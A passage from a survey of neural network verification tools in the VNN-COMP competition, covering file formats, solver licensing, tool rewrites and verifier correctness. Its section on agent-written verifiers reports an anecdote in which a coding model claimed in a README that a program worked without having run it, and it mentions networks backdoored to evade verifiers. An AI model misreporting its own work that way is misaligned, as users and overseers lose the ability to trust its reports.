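For this reason the organisers published their evaluation platform as open source. A team can now install it on its own server, where the platform runs the same steps inside a Docker container, and find most installation faults without using the organisers' budget. It can't find all of them, because a tool that works with the team's own GPU and driver may fail on the A10G. Ladner and colleagues admit that the plan assumes every entrant has a server, and they invite those who don't to tell them. They also write that the platform would make it easier to leave AWS. If the competition does leave, someone else will have to provide identical machines, or the results will be harder to compare.

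The published platform could also help with reproduction. Someone could install the 2024 entries on a current machine, using each entry's own scripts, and count how many still give the same verdicts.

The platform also needs maintenance. For VNN-COMP 2025, participants could submit tools and benchmarks through a website at the Technical University of Munich. Ladner and colleagues thank one person, Volkan Şahin, for developing and maintaining the evaluation system.

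Teams also contribute their own time, which no sponsor pays for. Between April and July, each team has to write the scripts, read through the proposed benchmarks, add missing operations and choose settings. A new file format adds to the work.

### The move to VNN-LIB 2.0

Seven months after Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, all 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition came in both the old and new versions. A tool that failed on a new file could read the old one, so supporting the new version was optional. SobolBox, for example, accepts only version 1.0 but still competed on eleven benchmarks.

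The extended track gives a better idea of which tools could read the new format, because four of its six benchmarks came only in version 2.0. One of these four involves a property of two networks at once, which version 1.0 could not express. Six tools solved at least one problem in the four benchmarks: α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, CORA and n2v. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved problems in all four. Of the seven established tools, NeuralSAT, nnenum and SobolBox have no results on these benchmarks. They may be missing for other reasons, such as networks they don't support, so six is a lower bound on the number of tools that can read the new format.

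PyRAT's developers report that they extended the tool to properties with several inputs and several networks, which was possible because its method for computing bounds already tracks how different quantities relate to each other. A tool that bounds each neuron separately would need more than a new parser to give useful answers about such properties.

The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027, along with the standard's own command line. Any team that relied on the old files in 2026 will then have to update its tool or drop out. Tools that left the competition earlier will fall further behind, because nobody has a deadline for updating them. Comparing MN-BaB with a 2027 entrant will probably require translating the benchmarks back into the old format, which will be impossible for some of them.

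### Competition copies

Five of the thirteen entries in 2026 came from repositories separate from the tool's main one: α,β-CROWN, Agate, Bright, CORA and nnenum. The α,β-CROWN team published a new copy each year from 2024 to 2026, each with a notice directing other users to the main version. The other eight entries link to a general repository, and most identify a specific commit.

Keeping a separate competition copy preserves the code behind a published result, but it also means that a reader who sees that α,β-CROWN came first and installs the main version gets a different program from the one that won. Its developers advise against using the competition copy. Copies also add to the number of versions of a tool. Arjomandbigdeli's entries came from a personal account, which brings the versions of nnenum to at least four.

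The commit identifiers are not fully reliable either. Brix et al. and Kaulen et al. give the same identifier for CORA in 2024 and 2025, although the 2025 description includes a new method for narrowing down the inputs. NeuralSAT has the same identifier in 2025 and 2026, but its start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds. Somebody probably copied an old line into the new description. In that case, anyone who followed the 2026 reference for NeuralSAT would unknowingly test the 2025 version.

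### Does competing keep a verifier alive?

Competing probably helps keep a verifier maintained. Since 2023, 19 of 22 entries have been followed by another from the same tool the next year, a far better record than that of academic verifiers in general. VeriGauge fell five years behind its dependencies, which could not go unnoticed in a tool that has to be installed on a rented machine every July.

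The deadline also helps with handovers. Diego Manzanas Lopez was listed first on NNV's team in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 he was no longer listed, and Samuel Sasaki, who had been on the team in both earlier years, was listed first. The new students on nnenum had to get the program working on a machine they did not control within months of taking it over. Without a competition, they might not have discovered what they didn't know until after the previous student had left.

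Since 2025, entrants have also been able to publish short papers about their tools in SAIV's proceedings, and four of that year's seven tools had one. Members of the tool teams review these papers. A doctoral student who spends a year repairing a tool can therefore get a publication from that work.

However, much of the work that the competition rewards is tuning for its benchmarks, which is of little use to anyone else. NNV's developers write that they tailor the solver's approach to each benchmark, and in 2025 PyRAT's described choosing different methods for different benchmarks. Every tool needs some settings, but weeks spent finding the best ones for 24 known benchmarks do not help a user with a different problem. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no such tuning, and it still came fourth. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

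Some tools have left the competition despite placing well. VeriNet came second and OVAL third in 2021, and MN-BaB came second and VeriNet third in 2022. All three had left by 2023, while NNV, which finished well behind VeriNet and OVAL in 2021, still competes. If the competition itself kept tools maintained, the most successful ones should have been the most likely to stay.

A simpler explanation is that the groups with the people and the interest to maintain a verifier are also the ones that enter the competition. The organisers' own tools offer some evidence for this. Bak, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu wrote the report on the 2021 competition, and their groups entered nnenum, NNV and NeuralVerification.jl. Two of those three tools were still competing in 2026, compared with one of the other nine. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report were also on the teams of tools entered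 that year. A professor who helps to run the competition has a personal reason to keep a tool in it, and would probably have kept working on verification anyway. The numbers are too small to prove this, and Haoze Wu has remained an organiser even though Marabou has stopped entering.

The best evidence on whether competing keeps a tool maintained would come from tools that stopped competing while their groups stayed the same. There are two such cases, NNV and Marabou, and neither tool was abandoned. NNV skipped 2022, and its developers presented version 2.0 at CAV in 2023. Marabou last entered in 2024, and its developers were still teaching people to install it in 2026.

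## Dependence on Gurobi, MATLAB and other licensed software

NNV and Marabou both continued after a break from the competition, but they have different licence requirements. NNV runs only in MATLAB, a commercial program, so a user without a MATLAB licence cannot run it, however well its developers maintain it. Marabou needs no licence, though it can use Gurobi, a commercial solver, to run faster.

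### What a solver contributes

Take a ReLU neuron with input a and output z = max(0, a). If a can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron is *unstable*, meaning that it may be on or off. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) describes such a neuron exactly, using a binary variable d that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

z ≥ 0
z ≥ a
z ≤ u·d
z ≤ a − l·(1 − d)

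The constraints force z = a and a ≥ 0 when d = 1, and z = 0 and a ≤ 0 when d = 0. The solver runs its own branch and bound over the values of d for all unstable neurons, skipping combinations it can rule out early. A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2^k combinations.

A linear program (LP) avoids the search by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint then requires d to be at least z/u, and the fourth requires it to be at most (a − l − z)/(−l). A suitable d exists only if

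z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, this confines the neuron to a triangle. The triangle includes some points the neuron cannot reach, but it contains every point on the ReLU curve, so a proof that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the neuron.

In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The first output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the total is at most 1. This is enough to prove the limit of 1.5 without a cut, which interval arithmetic needed because its bound was 2.

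This proof does not need a solver, because linear bound propagation adds the same two lines and reaches the same limit of 1. A GPU can do this for thousands of pieces at once.

On deeper networks, an LP can give tighter bounds than linear bound propagation because it keeps both lower lines of the triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Linear bound propagation keeps only one line per neuron, z ≥ s·a, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The lower line doesn't matter in the worked example, where the network adds both outputs and only their upper limits count. It matters in deep networks because later layers also subtract outputs. For example, x/2 − ReLU(x) has a maximum of 0 on [−1, 1]. The LP gives exactly 0, while bound propagation with a slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper limit of 0.5.

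A slope of one half would also have given 0. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the GPU, which recovers much of the LP's advantage without a solver.

The LP is not exact either. If p and q both lie in [−1, 1], the largest value of ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q) is 2. Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so the relaxation limits the sum to (p + q + 2)/2 + (p − q + 2)/2 = p + 2, which can reach 3. An MILP considers the four on-off combinations and returns 2. In a deep network the LP's errors build up, because loose bounds on one layer widen the range from l to u in the next, and wider ranges make larger triangles. An MILP avoids this error, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. The α,β-CROWN team uses an MILP only for smaller networks.

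### The entrants by licence

In each year's competition report, every team reports the hardware and licences its own tool needs. The table takes its entries from these reports where possible, and from the organisers' summary tables for NeuralSAT and PyRAT in 2024 and SobolBox in 2025.

| What a user needs | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, vibecheck |
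| No licence, with Gurobi as an option | Marabou, nnenum | nnenum | ACT, nnenum |
| MATLAB | CORA, NNV | CORA, NNV | CORA, NNV |
| A licence for the verifier itself, which is closed source | | PyRAT | PyRAT |
| No licence | NeVer2, PyRAT | SobolBox | Agate, n2v, SobolBox, SuperSimple |

Ladner and colleagues' 2026 summary table understates the need for licences. It lists no external licence for Bright, vibecheck or nnenum, but the developers of Bright and vibecheck list Gurobi, and nnenum's developers list it as optional. According to the table, seven of the thirteen tools need no licence, but the developers' own entries reduce that number to four. The 2024 report by Brix and colleagues has the opposite error, listing Gurobi for Marabou, whose developers wrote that it needs no licence.

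PyRAT probably did not change between 2024 and 2025. The organisers intended the licence column for outside software, not the tool's own licence, so an empty entry for a closed-source tool was correct.

About half of the tools have needed Gurobi or MATLAB each year: four of eight in 2024, four of seven in 2025 and six of thirteen in 2026. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) already lists MATLAB as a requirement for NNV. Of the six tools new in 2026, none needs MATLAB, two need Gurobi, one can use Gurobi and three need no licensed software.

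"Required" also covers different degrees of dependence. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for some benchmarks, while NeuralSAT uses it for all its linear programs. Bright, a tool for testing new splitting methods, passes some subproblems to an MILP solver.

The seven highest-placed tools in the 2026 competition all needed Gurobi, MATLAB or a licence for closed-source software. The six that needed no licence took the bottom six places. Licensed software may not explain the difference, since SuperSimple is deliberately basic, Agate was unfinished, n2v was new and SobolBox does not produce sound proofs. PyRAT came third, and its developers describe using their own method to bound neurons, with no outside solver. Still, a user who rules out licensed software currently cannot use the strongest entrants.

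### Gurobi's licence terms

Gurobi gives academics the full solver for free. The table combines Gurobi's *End-User License Agreement* (2025) with the company's support and programme pages.

| Licence | Who can have it | How long it lasts | Docker containers | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic named-user | Faculty, staff and students of degree-granting institutions | One year | No | One person on one machine |
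| Academic Web License Service (WLS) | The same people | 90 days, renewable | Yes | Constant internet connection, two sessions at once |
| Academic site licence | A university, for its staff and students | One year, renewable | Yes, except on the licence server | University network only |
| Take Gurobi With You | Recent graduates in a job | One year | No | One licence per department of an employer |
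| Commercial | Anyone who pays | Usually a yearly subscription | Some types | Price on request |

Academics can use Gurobi's free licences only for research, teaching and coursework. They have to activate the named-user and WLS licences from their university's network, according to Gurobi's *Always Free for Academics*. The WLS licence also works on rented cloud machines, but Gurobi does not offer academics its own cloud service, Instant Cloud.

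These rules exclude some people who work on verifiers, including researchers at public institutes that grant no degrees and unaffiliated developers such as Agate's author. Gurobi has also ended its free academic programme in China, Hong Kong and Macau, so academics there have to buy a commercial licence. It can change the terms of its licence agreement with 30 days' notice, although a customer who objects can keep the old terms until the current licence period ends.

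Gurobi's simplest academic licence does not work inside a Docker image, so anyone reviewing an artifact in that form needs a WLS licence. Gurobi forbids users to share WLS keys, so authors cannot put their own key in the image, and each reviewer has to register separately. The WLS licence lasts 90 days, which is easily long enough for a review at CAV or TACAS.

Gurobi's WLS servers accept only supported versions of the solver, and support ends three years after a major release. A verifier that fixes its Gurobi version, as artifact committees recommend for any dependency, will eventually be unable to get a licence from these servers, even if its container image still contains the solver. ERAN's README specifies Gurobi 9.1.2, but the academic WLS licence needs version 10 or later, so a researcher with that licence could not run ERAN's version of the solver in a container. They might still manage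 with a site licence, or by installing the old solver directly on a computer with a named-user licence.

A reader without a licence who wants to try the software can use the size-limited one that comes with Gurobi's Python package. According to Gurobi's *Pricing and Licensing*, it covers problems with up to 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints and is for non-commercial use only. With the encoding above, each unstable neuron adds two variables (z and d) and three constraints besides z ≥ 0. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so it needs at most 605 variables and 900 constraints, plus a few for the property, which is within the limits. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, so an encoding with one variable per input exceeds the variable limit before any neurons are added. Gurobi then reports that the model is "too large for size-limited Gurobi license".

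The size-limited licence also expires after six months under the agreement, and an example message from Gurobi gives an expiry date of 24 November 2025. An old copy of the package inside a Docker image will therefore probably fail to solve even the worked example, which has only five variables.

A doctoral student who built a verifier on Gurobi loses the right to a free academic licence on leaving university. The Take Gurobi With You programme offers one more year to applicants who graduated within the past 24 months, have held an academic licence before, and supply proof of employment and their manager's approval. The programme is meant for using the solver at work, so it poorly suits someone who wants to repair an old verifier in their spare time. Unless the graduate's new employer is a university or pays for Gurobi, the person who knows the code best has only the size-limited licence,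 which is large enough to test a repair on ACAS Xu but not on a CIFAR-100 image network.

A company that wants to check a neural network in its product cannot use Gurobi's academic licences. It can ask for a free trial, which typically lasts two weeks, but it may use the trial only for testing, not for development, and may not publish benchmark results from it. After that it needs a subscription. Commercial customers also may not publish comparisons between Gurobi and competing solvers, even if they find that their verifier runs just as well with a free one.

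Academics have more freedom on this point. They may publish comparisons with open-source solvers but need Gurobi's written approval for comparisons with commercial software.

### MATLAB and PyRAT

Dependence on MATLAB is harder to remove than dependence on Gurobi. A verifier calls Gurobi at a few points in its code, where a developer can substitute another solver. NNV and CORA are written in MATLAB, so removing it means rewriting the whole program. n2v began as such a rewrite.

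Development in MATLAB has continued despite the rewrite. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the older tool that adds support for graph neural networks, video and 3D images, errors in a network's weights, and fairness properties. The n2v entry in the 2026 competition mentions none of these additions, so a user who needs them will have to get MATLAB, at least for now.

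Universities often have MATLAB licences for staff and students, so the people who write NNV and CORA don't notice the cost. A small company, or a reviewer whose institution doesn't subscribe, has to buy a licence. MATLAB alone may not be enough, because NNV's built-in solver, linprog, belongs to the Optimization Toolbox.

PyRAT users don't have to buy other software, but they need a licence from CEA for the verifier itself. In 2025 its developers listed only a closed-source licence, and in 2026 they added that academics can get a free licence for research. An academic reviewer can therefore run PyRAT and compare its verdicts with those of other tools. The free licence doesn't cover commercial work, so a company would have to negotiate a licence with CEA.

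Outsiders cannot read PyRAT's code to see how it reaches a proof, so users have to trust its developers' statement that it accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. Outsiders can still infer some things from the software PyRAT is built on. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives programmers no control over the direction of rounding. This is consistent with the developers' statement, which covers only the CPU.

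### Replacing the solver

Several verifiers can use a free solver. nnenum can use GLPK, the GNU Linear Programming Kit, and n2v sends its linear programs in batches to HiGHS, which is also open source. MIPVerify's README recommends Gurobi to people who have a licence and HiGHS to those who don't, and the tool accepts any solver that works with JuMP, Julia's library for optimisation.

nnenum's developers moved towards a commercial solver. In 2024 Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak added the option of using Gurobi instead. They would hardly have taken the trouble if GLPK had been fast enough, but their competition descriptions don't give running times for either solver. The n2v description has no such comparison for HiGHS.

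Competition results can't answer the question either. n2v finished behind NNV in 2026, but the two differ in programming language, age and much else besides the solver. nnenum could use Gurobi throughout its fall in the rankings, so the choice of solver probably doesn't explain the decline.

NNV's developers come closest to a direct comparison, because their tool works with three solvers. NNV's *LP Solvers & Configuration* ranks linprog as the baseline, GLPK as faster and Gurobi as fastest, and calls Gurobi "significantly faster" on large problems, but gives no timings. It recommends GLPK, which is included with NNV, as a good default alternative. On an academic Gurobi licence, the developers would need Gurobi's approval to publish timings against linprog, which is commercial, but not against GLPK.

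The same guide names Gurobi as the preferred solver for NNV's competition entries, but NNV's licence line in 2026 lists only MATLAB. If the 2026 entry did use Gurobi, five tools needed it that year, at least to match their published results. NNV also switches solvers automatically when one is unavailable, which is convenient for most users but could mislead someone trying to reproduce a competition result. Without a Gurobi licence, NNV would still run, but more slowly, and it might time out on some problems it solved in the competition. The person might then blame the new machine or the verifier instead of the missing licence.

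A researcher could properly measure the performance gap between GLPK and Gurobi by running nnenum with each solver on the 186 ACAS Xu problems from the competition, using the same machine and time limits. Both runs together would take less than twelve hours, and Gurobi's academic licence permits publishing the results because GLPK is open source. The results would apply only to small networks, though, and the gap is likely to be wider on larger ones.

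Some developers are reducing their need for any solver. Solvers such as Gurobi routinely generate *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that remove parts of the triangles that real neurons cannot reach. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team added a method that derives cutting planes from subproblems the verifier has already proved, and said one advantage was that it doesn't depend on external MILP solvers on large networks. Two years later the team still lists Gurobi as a requirement for certain benchmarks, so the method has not replaced the solver everywhere.

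### The case for a commercial solver

Speed is the main reason to use Gurobi. A verifier may solve thousands of linear programs for one problem, and if each takes half as long, it can examine twice as many pieces of the problem before the time limit. The extra speed costs almost nothing for a doctoral student with a free licence, and the verifier may have no users outside the student's university in its first few years.

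Unlike most academic verifiers, Gurobi also has paid staff who maintain it. The company supports each major release for three years, corrects errors that paying customers report, and aims to respond within two business hours when a customer's production system stops working. Gurobi runs on Windows, Linux and macOS and has interfaces for Python, C++, MATLAB and several other languages. A small university group that wrote its own solver would have to do all this work itself. Academic users do not get the support service, but they get minor updates and benefit from corrections made for others.

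Errors are harder to investigate in a closed solver. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that the competition version of Marabou gave wrong proofs on a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. For these networks, Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could return "Infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where one should exist. The error could have come from Gurobi, from rounding or from the way Marabou encoded the problem. Marabou's developers could inspect their own code, but Gurobi's licence forbids reverse engineering, and academic users have no support contract.

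Open-source solvers can also give wrong answers, because the ordinary linear-programming routines in GLPK and HiGHS use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. But users who suspect an error can inspect the code and follow the calculation, and anyone can repeat it years later without a company's permission.

The safest arrangement for a research group is to make Gurobi optional, as Marabou, ACT and nnenum do. The developers can still use the faster solver for their experiments, and reviewers, graduates and companies can run the tool without a licence. If it times out on more problems without Gurobi, they can at least find out which ones. However, someone has to test the verifier with both solvers after every change, and a group of one or two people may not manage that for long.

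## Rewriting verifiers, including with AI coding agents

A research group can stop depending on an expensive licence or an outdated library by writing a new verifier instead of repairing the old one. Three new entries in VNN-COMP 2026 came from developers of older tools. The Vanderbilt group behind NNV entered n2v, the Stony Brook group behind nnenum entered vibecheck, and David Shriver, the lead developer of DNNV, entered Agate. Vibecheck's developers used an AI coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code on instruction. The table gives regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues, with the winner and two older tools for comparison.

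| Tool | Background | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | The winner | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | New, from nnenum's group | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| NNV | MATLAB tool from 2018 | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| n2v | Python successor to NNV | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| nnenum | Python tool from 2020 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| Agate | New, from DNNV's lead developer | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 |

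### n2v, the Python successor to NNV

n2v's developers write that they reimplemented NNV in Python, with direct support for PyTorch, to make it easier for people in machine learning and verification to adopt.

Both tools describe the values a layer can produce as a *star set*, which is a centre point plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear constraints on the weights. In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two neurons receive x and −x, so the star has its centre at (0, 0), one direction, (1, −1), and one weight between −1 and 1. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions. A ReLU neuron that could be on or off splits the star in two. Here the halves are (x, 0) for x ≥ 0 and (0, −x) for x ≤ 0, so the sum never exceeds 1. The tool may have to solve linear programs over the constraints to find out whether a neuron can switch, so a faster solver lets it finish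 more proofs.

n2v scored 86% as many points as NNV. It found more counterexamples but completed only 61% as many proofs. On CIFAR-100, n2v found 32 counterexamples and proved nothing, while NNV found 12 and proved 93 properties. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, NNV was ahead on both counts, with 130 proofs and 47 counterexamples against 80 and 38.

The difference in counterexamples probably comes from how the two tools search. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs. n2v follows the network's gradient towards a violation, which is easy because PyTorch computes gradients automatically. Sampling works well with five input dimensions, but random points rarely hit a violation when there are 3,072.

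The proofs are harder to compare, because both tools also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It runs the network on samples and estimates a range that contains the output with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks, so some of NNV's 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 may be probabilistic. The competition's tables do not separate the two kinds of proof.

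### Agate

Agate merges the network and the property into one model that expresses whether a violation exists. DNNF, Shriver's earlier tool, did something similar but produced a separate model for each subproblem. Agate then runs two methods in parallel, usually both on the GPU. One searches for a counterexample, and the other uses interval arithmetic and cuts the input range. Shriver describes Agate as an early, work-in-progress implementation.

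Agate completed 254 proofs but scored 0 because of penalties for 955 incorrect results. Shriver blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples before Agate writes them out. He has since fixed it and improved the tests.

The ACAS Xu results fit his explanation. Agate proved 85 of those properties and received 46 penalties, and other tools found counterexamples to 47. If all 46 penalties were for real counterexamples that Agate wrote out wrongly, a correct version would have scored 1,310 on that benchmark instead of −6,050.

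The explanation fits less well on cGAN, a benchmark of 21 problems on image-generating networks. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each proved eight of the properties, so at most 13 can have a counterexample, yet Agate received 18 penalties. Unless the other tools' proofs are wrong, Agate reported violations of at least five properties that hold. The same bug could have caused this, or Agate may have had another fault. Even if all 955 of its incorrect results had been right, Agate would have solved 1,209 problems, fewer than nnenum.

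Running the network on each counterexample in Agate's output files, as DNNV does for its verifiers, would have exposed the bug before the deadline. Shriver had no teammate to try the program after his last change.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak call vibecheck "vibe-coded". They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) define vibe coding in *Position* as developing software by repeatedly conversing with a large language model. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, uses the term more narrowly and does not count code as vibe-coded if someone has reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label how much of vibecheck's code Wehbe and Bak have read.

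Most of its methods come from published work. The developers list bound propagation, star sets, zonotopes (star sets whose weights each range freely between −1 and 1), MILP solving and an α-CROWN-style search for good slopes. They also include a branch-and-bound solver for the GPU, which they describe as "maybe new".

Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, whose development began in 2020. In the extended track, vibecheck scored 574 points and the winner scored the maximum of 600. Its largest known shortfall on a single benchmark was 33 of 60 problems solved, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN. Konstantin Kaulen had chosen the networks in that benchmark partly because α,β-CROWN was slow or timed out on them. The organisers' list of tools with incorrect results does not include vibecheck, n2v, NNV, PyRAT or Bright.

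VNN-COMP's website lists Bak as a general chair, along with Taylor Johnson of the NNV and n2v teams. This matters little for the scores, because a program ran every entry and the organisers published the result files and scoring scripts. Bak's group proposed three of the 24 regular benchmarks and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, so vibecheck had no unusual advantage from benchmarks its developers already knew.

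### Is a rewrite better than a repair?

If two people and a coding agent can write a competitive verifier in two months, repairing an old one may matter less. The Stony Brook group tried both. Its new verifier, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, while the older nnenum, which Wehbe also worked on in 2026, solved 1,378. A user with a large image network gains far more from the new program than from the repaired one.

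The advantage is much smaller on small networks. nnenum solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, with one penalty, and all 62 problems in an aircraft-maintenance benchmark. Vibecheck's developers list a GPU and Gurobi as requirements, so someone without either is still better off with a working copy of nnenum.

A rewrite also cannot reproduce an old paper's results, because they came from a different program. Someone using n2v to check NNV's proofs on ACAS Xu in 2026 would get 80 instead of 130, though both tools come from the same group and use star sets. A rewrite can show that a method works independently of its first implementation, which the ACM calls replication. Checking whether the published numbers were right still requires running the old code.

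Vibecheck also depended on older work. Its developers could draw on papers, the open code of α,β-CROWN and NNV, and tutorials for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, such as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Most of the test problems were public too. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and the organisers publish each tool's verdicts, so a developer can compare a new program's answers with those of established tools. If other groups had let their tools and benchmarks disappear, the same two months would probably have produced a weaker verifier.

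Vibecheck will need maintenance like any other verifier, because its GPU driver, tensor library and Gurobi licence will go out of date. The students who took over nnenum could ask Bak about code he had written himself, but the next student to work on vibecheck may find that nobody remembers why a particular function exists. A coding agent could help by reading the code, but it would have to infer the original reasons from the code, the tests and any notes.

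Mitchell and Shaaban expect vibe-coded projects to have trouble at this stage. Developers report growing technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), security problems and repeated rewriting of the same code, which Mitchell and Shaaban attribute to models failing to reconcile all the requirements a user has added over time. A verifier has many such requirements, since every bound for every type of layer has to err on the safe side. Their 2025 position paper predates the model that wrote most of vibecheck, so its warning may be out of date.

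Newer models still make some of these mistakes. Vojdani's lecture slides, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (2026), show an exchange in which he asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a program and proof that it worked. When the demonstration gave unexpected output, the model acknowledged that it had not run the program before claiming in the README that it worked. This is one anecdote, and Wehbe and Bak had the competition's problems to test against. But someone who inherits an agent-written verifier should run the commands in its documentation before relying on that documentation.

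### Agents that port and run other software

Coding agents do best when they can check their work automatically. In December 2025 Willison listed four HTML5 parsers, by Emil Stenström in Python, Willison himself in JavaScript, Anil Madhavapeddy in OCaml and Kyle Howells in Swift. Each author let an agent work against a public test suite until the parser passed.

He also timed several parsers on the same input. An established parser in Rust took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript version 1,035, the Swift version 1,313 and the Python version 4,189. Some of the gap comes from the choice of language, but a port can pass its tests and still be several times slower. This may not matter for a web page, but a slower verifier times out on more problems.

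A verifier is also harder to test than a parser, because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems in advance. An agent can compare the new verifier's verdicts with those of other tools, but it may copy a method that those tools all implement wrongly.

Agents can also run tools that people find hard to set up. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* presents instructions that let agents such as Claude Code choose a software verifier, run it in isolation and interpret the result, with no manual installation. The instructions cover more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators through the FM-Tools Marketplace, a community-maintained collection of tool data that SV-COMP also uses. The collection identifies each tool and how to run it, so the agent does not have to repair anything. Neural network verification has no equivalent collection, so an agent would first have to find a working version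 of each tool.

An agent might be good at the repairs that VeriGauge needed. A Python 2 print call or a missing package stops the installation with an error message, and the agent can keep making changes until the message disappears. The agent would be less likely to notice a fault like the one in Auto-Verify, which ignored the tuned settings without reporting an error. A useful trial would give an agent the 2022 competition version of MN-BaB and a current machine, then compare the repaired program's verdicts with the published ones, problem by problem, to see whether the agent had changed the verifier's behaviour to make it run.

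### Ny, a verifier in one commit

alabsystems' *ny* is a new verifier in Rust, inspired by α,β-CROWN, that did not enter VNN-COMP 2026. Its creator, Andrew Yates, does not state in the README whether he used coding agents. The program avoids several of the dependencies that make older verifiers hard to run. It uses its own solver instead of Gurobi, and its default GPU code is not limited to Nvidia cards. In exchange, Yates has to maintain a solver as well as a verifier.

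The repository has about 11,800 tests but only one commit, so an outsider cannot see how the program developed or how faults were found. Yates has run it on the 2025 competition's benchmarks, but he warns that the results are not an official rank and that he did not keep the counterexamples. In the README's example, the program proves that |x|, the function in the worked example, stays below 1.9999999 on [−1, 1], which is much easier than proving an upper bound of 1.5.

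Ny can also write a certificate, a file of exact fractions that a separate program can check. A user could then check each proof without trusting the code that found it, which would make it less important to understand an agent-written verifier. Ny produces certificates only for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, which excludes most of the image networks in the competition.

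### The limits of developers' own accounts

Wehbe and Bak's entry in the competition report states how long the work took and which model they used, but not the hours they spent, the cost or how often they had to correct the agent. Bak describes the process in a blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (July 2026). He wrote nnenum and has helped to run the competition since its early years, so he knew which methods to ask for and could recognise an implausible result. The two months they took is therefore a poor estimate of how long a company's engineers, or a new doctoral student, would need.

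Developers also choose what to disclose. n2v's team explains why it moved to Python but not why the new tool proves so much less than the old one. Shriver's explanation is plausible for most of Agate's penalties, but outsiders can't easily check it because he shares the full source code only on request.

George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader in AI* (2025) reports that NeuralSAT took second place in the 2024 competition, but the organisers' report ranks it eighth. The university may have used a provisional ranking.

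The competition's scores are better evidence than any of these accounts, but they cover only the competition's own problems. Vibecheck's developers could test it on most of these problems in advance, and nobody has yet published a study like König's that runs vibecheck with default settings on other networks. Vibecheck's clean record is also limited evidence, because a false proof would usually go unnoticed and earn full points if no other tool found a counterexample.

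## Tests of whether verifiers give correct answers

A verifier can install, run and rank highly in a competition while reporting some false properties as proved. A false proof gives users nothing to test, so it is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample or when the problem's author already knew the answer.

### How a working verifier can be wrong

Coding errors are the most ordinary cause of wrong answers. A verifier needs separate code for each type of layer, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe writing it as tedious, repetitive and error-prone. If that code sets a neuron's upper limit too low, the verifier ignores values the neuron can reach and may report that a property holds when one of those values violates it.

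Rounding is harder to avoid. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In the usual 32-bit format, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is only about 0.93749994. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, which lies halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, making the result slightly too small. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the proof would not hold for the program.

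Errors this small matter when a property holds by a narrow margin, or when someone exploits them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who wrote an algorithm that finds inputs that violate properties verifiers had proved. They also cite Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

By default, the solver Gurobi stops working on an MILP once its best solution and its proven bound on the optimum differ by less than 0.01%. A verifier that uses the best solution instead of the bound can underestimate a maximum, and so report that a property holds when it fails by a tiny amount.

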